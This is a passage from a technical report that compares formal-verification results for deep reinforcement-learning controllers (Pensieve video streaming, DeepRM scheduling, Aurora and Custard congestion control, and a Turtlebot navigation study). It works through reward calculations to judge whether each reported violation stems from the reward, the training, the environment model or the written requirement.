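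These situations were hard to translate into a query because a chunk's download time multiplied by the network speed should equal its file size, and the solver can't handle a product of two variables. Without this constraint, it could return combinations of time and speed that no real download produces. Kazak and colleagues therefore ran 160 queries for each requirement, each with fixed past download times and speeds limited to a realistic range for those times. A query took 40 seconds on average on a laptop, or about 100 minutes for each set of 160.

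Pensieve violated both requirements. In 55 of the counterexamples for the fast network, it chose SD, the resolution furthest from the one required. We can't infer from these 55 cases how often Pensieve makes this mistake, because the researchers chose the download times and the solver then searched for failures. The counterexamples are still valid, but the method could not have proved either requirement, because it covered only 160 of infinitely many possible sets of download times.

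Eliyahu and colleagues examined whole short videos. Each run begins after the player has downloaded one chunk at the default resolution (the second lowest), with all older history entries at 0. They used bounded liveness because the number of remaining chunks falls at every step, so a run cannot loop.

Their fast-network requirement is much easier to meet than Verily's. The buffer always holds at least 4 seconds of video, each past chunk took less than 4 seconds to download, and Pensieve only has to choose something better than SD at least once. Pensieve failed at every k from 2 to 8. The counterexample for each k is a video of 4(k + 1) seconds, at most 36 seconds, in which Pensieve downloads every chunk after the first in SD. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward's high penalty for stalls caused this. The check doesn't show whether Pensieve would switch up later in a longer video.

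For the slow network, Eliyahu and colleagues found no violation at any k from 2 to 8. The queries for the two requirements took from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8.

This result and Verily's could both be right, even if the two teams had checked the same network. They appear to contradict each other, but the checks cover different inputs and set different requirements. Verily's counterexample has less than 4 seconds of video in the buffer. The formal condition in whiRL sets the buffer to exactly 4 seconds, although the informal description says "at most one chunk". In Verily's scenario the last chunk was always in SD, whereas a run that violates whiRL's requirement consists of choices above SD and follows a first chunk that was also above SD. A single wrong decision violates Verily's requirement, but whiRL's allows mistakes as long as Pensieve eventually picks SD.

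The later proof by Amir and colleagues comes closer to contradicting Verily's counterexamples. It succeeded at k = 1 in about 20 minutes, so it rules out even one wrong decision in the situations it covers. If those situations include a buffer below 4 seconds, either the added assumptions exclude Verily's counterexamples or the networks differ. If the proof keeps whiRL's condition of exactly 4 seconds, it doesn't cover Verily's counterexamples, and the two results don't conflict.

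### DeepRM

In the papers, DeepRM schedules jobs on a hypothetical cluster with 10 units of processor capacity and 10 units of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for a single time step, and a large job needs the entire cluster for 20 steps. Under two of the requirements, DeepRM should start a job when there is room for it, and under the other two it should wait when the cluster is full.

Kazak and colleagues found that DeepRM met the requirement in only one of the four scenarios, where it always started a lone large job on an empty cluster. In the other three, they found inputs for which it waited although half the cluster was free, or tried to start a job although nothing was free. Each query took a few seconds on average because the scenarios fixed most of the inputs.

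DeepRM's network receives the state of the cluster as a kind of image, in which infinitely many input values can describe the same situation, such as a processor at 50 per cent. The designers intended this range of values for visualisation. Kazak and colleagues let the solver choose any value in the range that matched the scenario, and found that some choices could trigger a bad decision even when every other input stayed the same. A counterexample for DeepRM may therefore depend on details that carry no information about the jobs or the cluster.

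Eliyahu and colleagues repeated the four checks on their deterministic version, but they report the results inconsistently. They number the requirement about five small jobs on a half-free cluster as property 1, and the one about a single large job on an empty cluster as property 2. They then report that property 1 holds and the other three fail, but they describe the successful result as a proof that DeepRM will start a single large job when all resources are free, which is property 2.

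The error is more likely in the number than in the description. If the description is correct, all four verdicts agree with Verily's, but if the number is correct, the two papers disagree about both requirements on starting jobs. The papers needn't agree, because Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own version of the network. Amir and colleagues state property 1 in yet another way, so their paper doesn't resolve the question.

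Amir and colleagues also report that DeepRM always ranks the second job in the queue above waiting. This can hardly apply to every input. The network would then never wait, but Eliyahu and colleagues found that it violates one of the two requirements on starting jobs, whichever way their numbering is read, and it can do so only by waiting. The finding by Amir and colleagues presumably concerns a full cluster. In that case the network would try to start a job whenever the cluster is full, so the violations there are not rare exceptions.

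### Custard and Aurora

A congestion controller that is alone on a link should use the available capacity. Kazak and colleagues asked whether Custard could get stuck at a rate far below it. They looked for a history in which the sending rate, the rate of acknowledged packets and the delay are all constant, no packets are lost, and the network's output leaves the sending rate unchanged. The next observation would then be identical to the last, so Custard would stay at the same rate forever.

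The solver found no history in which the controller stayed at one low rate, even when the researchers let the sent and received rates differ slightly. It could choose any sending rate up to 10⁹ megabits per second and any delay up to 100 milliseconds, and each query took about a minute. The result doesn't rule out other ways of wasting capacity, since a controller that alternated between two low rates or kept slowing down would also pass the check.

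The four requirements for Aurora cover more of these possibilities. Eliyahu and colleagues define excellent conditions as a history in which all ten entries have values in three ranges: latency gradients between −0.01 and 0.01, latency ratios between 1.00 and 1.01, and sending ratios of exactly 1. They define high losses with the same ranges for delay but with sending ratios of at least 2. This corresponds to a link that can store few waiting packets and drops the rest, so delays stay short while at least half the packets are lost. The runs may start from any state, since a route or the competing traffic can change at any moment. Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of such constants "fairly ad hoc".

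Aurora should slow down when losses are high. Eliyahu and colleagues found a history of high, fluctuating losses after which it kept its sending rate unchanged. Aurora can therefore fail to react at once, but it may still react later. They also searched for a loop in which losses stay high and the rate never falls, and found none up to k = 8. The search took seconds up to k = 3, minutes from 4 to 6, and hours at 7 and 8, and it exceeded the 24-hour limit at 9 and 10. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that a search for loops can also miss an endless run that never returns to the same state.

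Amir and colleagues closed both gaps by using k-induction to prove that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if losses stay high. Their proof doesn't rule out the failure to react at once, which they treat as an established violation in a talk. They also describe how to measure the extent of that failure. They keep the low delays and use binary search to find how high the sending ratio must be before Aurora always slows down. At each step, the solver searches for a violation with sending ratios between a midpoint and an upper limit set by the user. If it finds one, the threshold must be higher than the midpoint. Otherwise, it may be lower. The resulting threshold replaces an arbitrary constant and gives a weaker requirement that the controller satisfies.

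### Does Aurora speed up in excellent conditions?

The most serious conflict concerns excellent conditions, when Aurora should eventually raise its rate. Amir and colleagues report a proof that it does, but Eliyahu and colleagues report a counterexample at k = 2, in which Aurora repeatedly lowers its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there.

If both teams checked the same network under the same definitions, at least one of the two results must be wrong. The counterexample is a loop of states in which conditions are excellent and the rate does not rise. Repeating the loop gives a run of any length without an increase, but the proof rules out any run of k such states.

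Slightly different thresholds for "excellent" might seem to explain the difference, but whiRL's other verdicts make this unlikely. At k = 2, the query as printed requires the second state to equal the first. Each step shifts the history by one place, so the two can be equal only if all ten entries for each measurement are the same. Call this a steady history. Two of whiRL's verdicts apply to steady histories in excellent conditions:

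- Aurora never gets stuck at its current rate, so the output is never exactly 0.
- Aurora can fail to raise its rate forever, so for at least one steady history the output is 0 or less, and therefore negative.

A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its inputs, so it cannot go from negative to positive without passing through 0. The output must therefore be negative for every steady history in the range. So if Eliyahu and colleagues ran the queries as printed, their network always slows down in steady excellent conditions. That would be odd for a network trained with a reward similar to the original's, unless conditions were rarely so steady in training.

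The proof by Amir and colleagues implies the opposite. In steady conditions the same history can repeat indefinitely, so a network that didn't raise its rate the first time would never raise it, which the proof rules out. Their network must therefore always speed up in steady excellent conditions. A small change in the thresholds can't reconcile the two results, because the ranges would still overlap, and in the overlap one network slows down while the other speeds up.

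The teams may have used different networks. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's hyperbolic tangents and then trained a new version, which they report has 48 neurons. Amir and colleagues describe a network with one hidden layer of 48 neurons. The neuron counts match, but two training runs of the same architecture can produce different policies.

The environment models could also differ. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the network's output determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry of the history, but the inputs they list include no sending rate, only the ratio of packets sent to packets received. It is unclear what this condition did in the actual query. An extra constraint on which states can follow one another could change which loops the solver can find.

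Alternatively, one of the papers may describe its result incorrectly. Amir and colleagues describe the earlier result more mildly, writing that whiRL "could not verify" the liveness requirements for Aurora and presenting the violation in excellent conditions as a failure to raise the sending rate at the next step. This account is compatible with their proof, because a controller can fail to raise its rate at one step and still raise it at the next. But it does not match the earlier paper, which describes a rate that falls to the minimum and stays there. Katz and Schapira co-wrote both papers, but the later one does not explain the change.

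Both teams published their code and experiments. Amir and colleagues titled theirs *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021). Running the later team's query on the earlier team's network would show whether the networks differ or one of the reports is wrong. Until someone does this, Aurora's slowdown in excellent conditions is a poor example of a faulty reward, because the published controller may not behave this way.

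## Was the reward, the training or the written requirement at fault?

A faulty reward is not the reason for a violation if the policy would have earned more by complying with the requirement. None of the three papers on Pensieve, Aurora and DeepRM makes this comparison, so the calculations below are this report's own. They use simple forms of the rewards, and most of the conclusions don't depend on the exact weights.

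### The stall-penalty explanation

Eliyahu and colleagues "speculate" that Pensieve failed their fast-network check but passed the slow-network one because its reward penalises stalls so heavily. They suggest a stronger incentive to use the available bandwidth might help.

Eliyahu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Aurora. They checked both controllers at several points in training, which lasted 7 episodes for Aurora and 10 for Pensieve. Aurora met two of its four requirements after the first episode and still met them at the end of training, but it never met the other two. Pensieve also learned early to meet the requirements that its finished network met. They hypothesise that both rewards penalise a few situations very heavily, so training quickly teaches the network to avoid those situations but may never teach it the rest.

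A bias toward one kind of action could explain the same results more simply. A network that always picks the lowest resolution passes the slow-network check and fails the fast-network check, even if it has learned nothing about stalls. A congestion controller that slows down in almost every situation never gets stuck at its current rate and always slows down eventually when losses are high, but it doesn't speed up in excellent conditions. This matches whiRL's results for Aurora. It also matches Aurora's failure to slow down at once, if the rare exceptions include some histories with high losses. A network could have such a bias after one episode because of its random initial weights. Checking untrained networks would show whether the early passes reflect any learning, but Eliyahu and colleagues report no such checks.

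Eliyahu and colleagues also stress the mismatch between training and deployment, which is unrelated to the reward. Designers train congestion controllers on emulated networks but expect them to work on the Internet, where routes change and new traffic appears. Eliyahu and colleagues give this mismatch as a major reason to verify such systems, and they treat a counterexample as a possible sign that the policy needs more training or more data. So they do not regard failed checks in general as evidence of a bad reward.

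### Pensieve on a fast network

Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, describe Pensieve's reward as a widely used measure of viewing quality. A simple version for a single chunk is:

reward = q − μ·s − |q − q′|

Here q is the chunk's bitrate in megabits per second (Mbps), q′ is the previous chunk's bitrate, s is the stall time in seconds, and μ is the penalty per second of stall. Pensieve's two lowest bitrates are 0.3 and 0.75 Mbps, and its highest is 4.3 Mbps. The examples with stalls below assume μ = 4.3, so one second of stall cancels the quality of a chunk at the highest bitrate.

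In the failed check, the player has already downloaded one chunk at 0.75 Mbps, and Pensieve then picks 0.3 Mbps for all n remaining chunks. If playback never stalls, the two options earn:

- staying at 0.75 Mbps: 0.75n
- dropping to 0.3 Mbps: 0.3n − 0.45

Staying therefore earns 0.45(n + 1) more. In the longest counterexample n is 8, and the totals are 6 for staying and 1.95 for dropping. Staying also earns more on every chunk, so discounting can't reverse the result. Raising the stall penalty μ can't reverse it either, because μ doesn't affect either total. Dropping to the lowest resolution can earn more reward only if staying at 0.75 Mbps risks a stall.

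The size of that risk depends on the buffer and the network speed. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) describes the simulator used to train the controller. In the simulator, the buffer drains by the download time during each download, then grows by the length of the new chunk. Playback stalls if the download takes longer than the video in the buffer lasts.

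Eliyahu and colleagues' requirement covers only runs in which every past chunk took less than 4 seconds to download. The first chunk held 4 seconds of video at 0.75 Mbps, so the network must have been faster than 0.75 Mbps at the start. If it keeps that speed, each further chunk at 0.75 Mbps also arrives within 4 seconds. The buffer then always holds at least 4 seconds of video, so playback never stalls, and the reward favours the required behaviour.

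However, the network may slow down after the first chunk and still count as fast. A chunk at 0.3 Mbps is only 1.2 megabits, so it downloads in about 3.9 seconds at a speed of 0.31 Mbps. At that speed, a chunk at 0.75 Mbps would take 9.7 seconds. With 4 seconds in the buffer, playback would stall for 5.7 seconds and lose about 24 points, far more than the 4.05 points that staying at 0.75 Mbps could gain over eight chunks. Pensieve would be right to pick the lowest resolution here, and the requirement would be at fault, because its test for a fast network is based on download times and ignores chunk size.

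Eliyahu and colleagues write that the inputs in their counterexamples indicated Pensieve should have chosen a higher resolution. But they don't report the download times, so a reader can't tell whether the counterexamples involve a steady network or one that slowed to 0.31 Mbps.

Pensieve also has to choose before it knows how fast the next download will be. Suppose one chunk remains, the last chunk was at 0.75 Mbps, and the buffer holds 4 seconds. If the speed holds up, staying earns 0.75 and dropping earns 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, a difference of 0.9. If the speed falls to 0.31 Mbps, staying costs an additional 24.4 points, while dropping still causes no stall. With p as the probability of such a fall, dropping is better on average if:

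24.4p > 0.9, or p > 3.7 per cent

So a risk of about one in 27 is enough to make the lowest resolution the better choice. A smaller stall penalty would raise this threshold in proportion. A 10-second buffer would remove the risk, because the slow download would finish in time.

If speeds fall this often in the training data, the optimal policy may violate the requirement, which would make this a reward fault by definition. Even so, viewers who hate stalls might prefer the cautious policy, in which case the requirement should be corrected rather than the reward. Identifying the fault would require knowing the buffer levels in the counterexamples, how often speeds drop suddenly in training, and roughly what viewers want.

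Starting at a low resolution can also be sensible, because it builds up a buffer that allows a higher resolution later. Mao and colleagues show a run of Pensieve trained with a different reward, which strongly favours high-definition video. It downloads chunks at 0.3 Mbps until the buffer is large, then jumps to 1.85 Mbps and stays there for nearly 80 seconds. The counterexamples last 36 seconds at most, which leaves little time to benefit from a larger buffer. Pensieve's inputs include the number of chunks left, so it could learn to treat short videos differently. But if the training videos were all much longer, it was never trained on the start of a video with only a few chunks left. It may then have started a short video the way it would start a long one, which would be a coverage gap.

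### Other evidence on how well Pensieve learned

Dethise and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for linear constraints to check a Pensieve network that its designers had supplied. They mapped its decisions at different buffer levels and network speeds, with the other inputs held at average values. With 6 seconds of video in the buffer and a speed below 1.25 Mbps, Pensieve always chose 0.3 Mbps, even if the last chunk was at 0.75 Mbps. They call this behaviour safe because it refills the buffer.

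The policy is quite cautious. At a connection speed of 1.25 Mbps, a video chunk encoded at 0.75 Mbps takes 2.4 seconds to download, so the speed would have to drop by more than 60 per cent before playback stalled. Eliyahu and colleagues found similar caution in a network they trained themselves, so it is less likely to be an accident of a single training run. However, they followed the designers' training instructions, so the similarity could come from the reward, the training data or the learning algorithm.

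Another finding by Dethise and colleagues is harder to explain by caution. Earlier studies had noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose 1.2 Mbps. Dethise and colleagues therefore tested conditions that should suit this bitrate perfectly, with a measured speed of exactly 1.2 Mbps, the previous chunk also at 1.2 Mbps, and a moderate buffer. Under these conditions, 1.2 Mbps was never the network's most probable choice. They then proved that this holds whenever the last four speed measurements are 1.2 Mbps, whatever the other inputs.

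On a steady link, this choice reduces the reward. A chunk at 1.2 Mbps takes exactly 4 seconds to download, so the buffer stays the same size. Over a long video, the average bitrate can't exceed the link's speed, and each change of bitrate incurs a penalty. Holding 1.2 Mbps therefore earns as much as any policy can, except near the end of the video, when a player can drain its buffer to get higher quality. A lower bitrate could be justified if the link might slow down, but poor learning seems the better explanation because the proof also covers cases with a very full buffer, where that risk should matter little.

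File sizes also had little effect on the network's decisions. In two situations, Dethise and colleagues let the sizes of the next chunk take any values in their allowed ranges, and the decision never changed, even if the chunk at 0.75 Mbps was as large as the one at 4.3 Mbps. The reward depends on file size, because larger files take longer to download and can cause stalls. But if file sizes always rose with the bitrate in training, the network had little opportunity to learn what to do when they didn't, which would be another coverage gap.

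There is also some evidence that the original training did not achieve the highest reward possible. The code repository *Pensieve PPO2* reports that a version trained with a different learning algorithm raised the average quality score from 0.924 to 0.989, or by 7 per cent. This is the repository's own figure, and an average over test runs can't show which decisions improved. But the gain suggests that the original policy was not optimal on those tests, and therefore that its mistakes did not all result from optimising the reward.

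### Two failures that the stall penalty doesn't explain

The stall penalty is a poor explanation for the violations that Kazak and colleagues found with Verily. Their fast-network check concerns the last chunk of a video that has been arriving quickly at the highest resolution. Under the simple reward, staying at 4.3 Mbps earns 4.3 points. Dropping to 0.3 Mbps earns 0.3 and loses 4 for the change, a total of −3.7. The required choice therefore earns 8 points more, unless playback stalls.

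The past downloads took less than 4 seconds each, which implies a speed above 4.3 Mbps. If the buffer holds 20 seconds, for example, the last chunk causes a stall only if the speed falls below 0.86 Mbps, a drop of at least 80 per cent. Yet Pensieve chose the lowest resolution in 55 counterexamples. A very high risk of sudden slowdowns could justify this choice, but the past downloads show no sign of one. A learning fault or a coverage gap is more likely, since training on whole videos includes the last chunk only once per video.

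In Verily's slow-network check, Pensieve made the opposite mistake and chose a higher bitrate, although the buffer was nearly empty and even chunks at 0.3 Mbps arrived too slowly. The simple reward gives no immediate benefit for switching up, because the penalty for changing bitrate exactly cancels the gain in quality. At a network speed of 0.29 Mbps, a chunk at 0.75 Mbps takes about 6 seconds longer to download than one at 0.3 Mbps, and all of that time is extra stall because the buffer is already too small to cover it. A high stall penalty should have discouraged this choice more than any other.

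The later proof by Amir and colleagues does not contradict the violation Verily found, even if both teams checked the same neural network. Their appendix fixes the buffer at exactly 4 seconds, whereas Verily's check covers smaller buffers. The requirement they proved is also weaker than the description "Pensieve picks SD on a slow network". It is met whenever some lower resolution scores above the highest one, so Pensieve would satisfy it even by choosing the second-highest.

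### Aurora after high losses

Rewards for congestion control usually give credit for throughput, the rate at which packets arrive, and subtract penalties for delay and loss:

reward = a·throughput − b·delay − c·loss

If Aurora's reward has this form, we can judge both of its reported violations without knowing the three weights, as long as they are all positive.

Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per second and store almost none, and Aurora sends 200. Then 100 packets arrive each second and half are lost. If Aurora slows to 190, still 100 arrive, but the loss falls from 50 to 47 per cent. Each further reduction lowers the loss without reducing throughput, until the rate reaches 100. The reward thus favours slowing down, as the requirement demands. (If c were 0, every rate above 100 would earn the same, and the designer would have forgotten to penalise loss.)

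This argument assumes that Aurora causes the losses by sending too much. A faulty link might instead lose half of all packets at any sending rate. Slowing from 200 to 190 would then reduce arrivals from 100 to 95 and leave the loss at 50 per cent, so the reward would favour keeping or raising the rate. Aurora's inputs are the same in both cases. Eliyahu and colleagues had a link with little storage in mind, but their formal condition also covers the faulty link. Links this bad are presumably rare, so this is a minor weakness in the requirement.

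The counterexample was probably unusual too, because its losses were high and fluctuated across the history. As printed, the requirement puts no upper limit on the sending ratio, so one entry could be 2 and the next 1,000, and a ratio of 1,000 means that 999 out of 1,000 packets were lost. Training may have included few histories like this. Steadier losses should have been common in Aurora's training, because a controller that tries different rates will regularly exceed a link's capacity. A gap in training coverage therefore seems the most likely cause, though only the training records could confirm it.

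### Aurora in excellent conditions

Eliyahu and colleagues report that Aurora slows to the minimum rate in excellent conditions, while the later proof implies that it speeds up. If the slowdown is real, a reward of the usual form doesn't explain it. When a link has unused capacity, raising the rate increases throughput without causing delay or loss, so the minimum rate earns the lowest reward.

The same readings can also come from a link that Aurora is already using fully. Raising the rate would then cause a queue or losses, and might lower the reward for that step. This could justify holding the rate, and so could explain a violation in which Aurora never speeds up, but it doesn't justify slowing down all the way to the minimum. If a queue has existed since the start of the connection, the lowest delay so far includes time spent in the queue, so the latency ratio is 1 even though slowing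 down briefly would reduce the delay. Once the queue is empty, slowing down further gains nothing.

If the reported result is correct, the remaining explanation is a learning fault or a coverage gap. As Eliyahu and colleagues suspect, heavy penalties for loss and delay could have pushed training towards a controller that slows down too readily. If so, changing the penalties might help, even though the optimal policy under the existing reward would already use the link.

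### DeepRM on a full cluster

When the cluster is full, DeepRM should wait, but it picks a job that doesn't fit. How much this matters depends on how the cluster handles the request. If the cluster ignores it and lets time pass, picking the job leads to the same next state as waiting, and to the same reward if the reward depends only on what happens to the jobs. Training then can't teach the network to prefer one action over the other, and the requirement rules out an action that has the same effect as the one it allows.

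If the request causes an error or removes the job from the queue, the violation is real. The cause would be a reward fault if the reward did not penalize such requests, and otherwise a learning fault or a coverage gap.

The environment model that Eliyahu and colleagues describe doesn't settle the matter. In it, when DeepRM starts a job, the job leaves the queue and takes up resources, and when DeepRM waits, the queue stays the same and running jobs progress. The model has no separate case for a job that doesn't fit. That case wasn't needed to check these requirements, because a single decision is enough to violate them, whatever follows.

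Amir and colleagues prove that DeepRM ranks job 2 above waiting at any level of load when the queue is full of identical jobs. They conclude that the network has learned a "suboptimal policy" with a bias towards job 2.

It is less clear whether the policy is suboptimal. Preferring job 2 over four identical jobs does no harm. If requesting a job that doesn't fit has the same effect as waiting, the policy starts a job whenever there is room and otherwise lets time pass, which is what the requirements were meant to ensure. The diagnosis by Amir and colleagues is right only if such a request has some other effect, or if it is sometimes better to leave capacity unused.

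The proof also helps interpret the two unclear verdicts from Eliyahu and colleagues. A network that ranks job 2 above waiting can't fail the check with five small jobs on a half-free cluster. If both teams used the same network, that check passed and the check with a single large job failed. The numbering of the results would then be right and the accompanying description wrong.

### Should DeepRM start every job that fits?

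If DeepRM did fail to start the lone large job, waiting may have served the goal of completing as many jobs as possible. The large job needs the entire cluster for 20 steps, and in that time the cluster could run 10 small jobs per step, or 200 in total. If small jobs arrive often, keeping the cluster free for them could be better than starting the large job at once. The large job might then wait for a very long time, which its owner would be unlikely to accept, but the designer would have to state a limit on waiting as a separate requirement.

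This defence is weaker for the check with five small jobs. Half the cluster is free, and each job needs a tenth of the cluster for one step. DeepRM can start all five and have the capacity back one step later. Waiting delays the jobs and gains almost nothing, so a sensible reward would favour starting them. Kazak and colleagues nevertheless found a violation in the released network.

The violation may also depend on the input values intended only for display. If the real system produces the values in the counterexample, the network has learned to react to meaningless details. If the system never produces them, the counterexample is spurious. In either case, giving the network one number for the load would be a more direct fix than changing the reward.

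### Hand-picked thresholds

Most of these requirements depend on numbers that the researchers chose by hand. For Aurora, excellent conditions include a latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01, so a connection with a minimum delay of 50 milliseconds qualifies only if its delay stays within half a millisecond of that minimum. Ordinary variation on the Internet can easily be larger. The sending ratio must also be exactly 1, so a single lost packet anywhere in the history puts the situation outside the requirement. Training may have included few histories this clean, which makes a coverage gap more likely.

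Whether an output counts as a violation also depends on the requirement's threshold. After high losses, an output of 0 violates the requirement and −0.0001 satisfies it, although both leave the sending rate practically unchanged. The output in the published counterexample was 0, so that example alone shows only that the network can keep its sending rate unchanged after high losses. The network may give clearly positive outputs for similar inputs.

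Amir and colleagues also use their binary search to measure the size of such a mistake. For excellent conditions, they fix the permitted range of inputs and search over the output instead, to narrow down the largest possible reduction in the rate. This takes a few seconds, but they don't report the resulting number. Even a well-trained network might not have learned to avoid a tiny reduction, because it would lower the reward only slightly, but a large reduction would need a better explanation.

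For Pensieve, Kazak and colleagues define a well-filled buffer as more than "X%" full but don't give a value for X. Readers need that value to judge whether the stall penalty could justify a low resolution, since a large buffer makes stalls very unlikely.

### Impossible inputs

A solver that may choose each input separately can combine values that never occur together. Aurora's latency gradient is the rate at which the delay changes, and the requirement allows values up to 0.01, at which the delay grows by 10 milliseconds every second. On the connection with a 50-millisecond minimum, the latency ratio would exceed its permitted limit of 1.01 after a twentieth of a second, so a loop can't keep the gradient at 0.01 and the ratio below 1.01. If the slowdown in excellent conditions occurred only in such loops, it would be a model fault. But whiRL's verdicts together imply that the network also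 slows down when the gradient is exactly 0, so impossible inputs don't account for the slowdown.

Eliyahu and colleagues handled the link between two of Pensieve's inputs, download time and network speed, by fixing one of them in their queries, but their description of the environment model includes no rule for the buffer. In a real player, the next buffer level follows from the current level and the download time. Under the rules they describe, the solver could choose any level of at least 4 seconds at each step, so a counterexample might be a run that no real player could produce. Recomputing the buffer levels from the download times would show whether this is true of each counterexample.

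Dethise and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their tool can use a training dataset to limit the values that the solver considers for each input. If an input takes only a few distinct values in the dataset, the solver considers only those. Otherwise, it considers the range between the lowest and the highest. They note that this method can miss constraints that involve several inputs at once, which somebody then has to write by hand. The constraints that matter for Aurora's gradient and Pensieve's buffer are of this kind.

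### The likeliest cause of each violation

None of these violations is a clear case of a faulty reward. The best candidate is Pensieve's failure on a fast network in whiRL, but even there the required behaviour would earn more reward on a steady connection. The table assumes that the rewards have the simple forms above. Confidence refers to the cause in the third column.

| System | Violation | Likeliest cause | Confidence |
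|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (whiRL) | Picks the lowest resolution throughout a short video on a fast network | Learning fault or coverage gap if the speed was steady; reward or requirement fault if sudden slowdowns were likely | Low |
| Pensieve (Verily) | Fails to pick the highest resolution for the last chunk despite fast downloads and a well-filled buffer | Learning fault or coverage gap | Medium |
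| Pensieve (Verily) | Picks too high a resolution on a slow network with a nearly empty buffer | Learning fault or coverage gap | Medium |
| Aurora (whiRL) | Keeps its rate after high, fluctuating losses | Coverage gap | Medium |
| Aurora (whiRL) | Slows to the minimum rate in excellent conditions | Learning fault or coverage gap, if the result is correct | Low |
| DeepRM (Verily and whiRL) | Picks a job when the cluster is full | Requirement fault, if the request has the same effect as waiting | Medium |
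| DeepRM (Verily) | Waits although five small jobs would fit | Learning fault, or a model fault if the display values never occur | Low |
| DeepRM (whiRL, verdict unclear) | Waits although a lone large job would fit | Requirement fault, if small jobs arrive often | Low |

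## Do policies with equal reward pass the same checks?

The network starts with random weights and its training uses random situations, so two training runs with the same reward function produce different policies, often with nearly the same score. If one policy meets a requirement and the other doesn't, comparing them shows, as a single counterexample can't, that a high score doesn't depend on the violation and that the reward leaves that part of the behaviour open.

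This doesn't fully rule out a fault in the reward. Let J* be the highest return that any policy can earn, and suppose a policy that passes the check earns J. The best compliant policy earns at least J, so requiring compliance lowers the highest possible return by at most J* − J. If J* is 100 and J is 97, the loss is at most 3 points. It could still be 2 points, in which case the optimal policy would violate the requirement, which is a reward fault by definition.

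If every policy fails, the reward may be the cause, but the policies also share training situations, a network design and usually a learning algorithm. Any of these could lead them all to the same mistake.

### A robot without a map

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi et al., 2022) made this comparison with 780 policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Seven laser sensors, spaced 30° apart, measure the distance to the nearest obstacle up to 1 metre away. Two more inputs give the direction and distance of the target. Each policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. At each step it moves the robot 5 cm forward or turns it 30° left or right on the spot.

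With dₜ as the distance to the target, the reward at each step is:

rₜ = 3·(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001

The robot earns an extra 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for a collision. The discount factor is 0.99.

The researchers used three learning algorithms. DDQN estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Reinforce directly adjusts the probability of each action according to the rewards that followed it. PPO also adjusts probabilities, but uses a second network to estimate returns and limits how much each update can change the policy. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and took five versions of the policy per seed, from different stages of training. They kept only policies with a success rate of at least 96 per cent in training.

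They then checked six requirements. In the three collision checks, an obstacle is within 18.5 cm, either straight ahead or 30° to one side, and all other sensors show at least 20 cm of free space. The robot has room to turn, so it must not move forward. The other three checks are for endless turning on the spot. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right, then left, and is back where it started, so a deterministic policy repeats the two turns forever. In a full cycle, it makes 12 turns in the same direction.

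The researchers made the sensor spacing equal to the turning angle to make these runs easy to model. After a turn, each reading moves to the neighbouring sensor, and only one reading is new.

### How many policies passed

There were 260 policies per algorithm. For the full cycles, the solver gave no verdict on about 29 per cent of the queries, nearly always because it reached the 12-hour limit. The table therefore gives, in brackets, the number of policies with a verdict.

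| Requirement | DDQN passes | Reinforce passes | PPO passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision straight ahead | 12 | 6 | 63 |
| No collision at front left | 1 | 5 | 64 |
| No collision at front right | 2 | 8 | 53 |
| No alternating loop | 0 | 115 | 45 |
| No full cycle to the left | 77 (of 133) | 185 (of 190) | 198 (of 224) |
| No full cycle to the right | 61 (of 117) | 97 (of 217) | 198 (of 228) |
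| All three collision requirements | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| All six requirements | 0 | 0 | 2 |

So 752 of the 780 policies failed at least one collision check, and only two got through all six checks.

It is risky to blame the reward when every policy fails a check. All 260 DDQN policies failed the check for the alternating loop, but 115 Reinforce policies with the same reward and a similar success rate passed it. Someone who had used only DDQN might have concluded that the reward leads to such loops.

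Reinforce failed differently, producing 120 policies that can get stuck turning right and only five that can get stuck turning left. The reward depends on distance and collisions and treats left and right alike, so it can't explain this bias unless the training arenas favoured one side.

Policies also lost good behaviour as training went on. In the full-cycle checks, there were 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO where a version met a requirement but a later version with the same seed did not, although every version kept its high success rate.

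### Did the reward favour these failures?

For the collisions, a rough calculation suggests that it did not. A step forward brings the robot at most 5 cm closer to the target, which is worth 0.15 if the reward measures distance in metres. According to Amir and colleagues, a robot that violates the requirement collides within two steps, so it can gain at most about 0.3 before it loses 1, for a total of about −0.7. If it turns instead, it can keep turning forever and lose only 0.001 per step, or 0.1 in total after discounting. Turning is therefore better by at least 0.6, wherever the target is.

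Endless turning is also a poor way to earn reward in most situations. Leaving aside the small rewards for progress, a robot with a probability p of reaching the target and 1 − p of colliding does better by driving if:

p − (1 − p) > −0.1, or p > 45 per cent

A policy that succeeds in 96 per cent of its runs should usually be well above this threshold. But the robot has no map, and the loop checks only require at least one free direction, which does not guarantee a route to the target. If no route exists, turning on the spot may be the best choice, and the requirement is too strong.

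Most of the collision failures are therefore learning faults or coverage gaps. A coverage gap is plausible because the solver can choose each sensor reading separately, so it can place an obstacle in front of one sensor and leave the two neighbouring sensors clear, as a thin pole would. If the training arenas contained mainly walls and large boxes, the policies rarely encountered such readings. Learning faults are also plausible, since a success rate of 96 per cent allows one failed run in 25.

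The researchers also tested policies on the physical robot and confirmed that those that failed checks did collide or get stuck, so these failures were not faults in the model. However, the paper summarises the tests in a short video and doesn't give the number of policies or trials, so the tests don't show how many of the solver's counterexamples could occur in practice.

The checks also counted a collision only if the score for moving forward exceeded the scores for both turns by a set margin. The researchers recorded about 4,000 ordinary decisions for each algorithm and chose a margin larger than the winning action's lead in three quarters of them. So the reported collisions are decisions that the network makes by an unusually wide margin. But a policy could pass even if it sometimes drives into an obstacle when the score for moving forward leads by less, so a pass doesn't fully prove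 that the policy meets the requirement.

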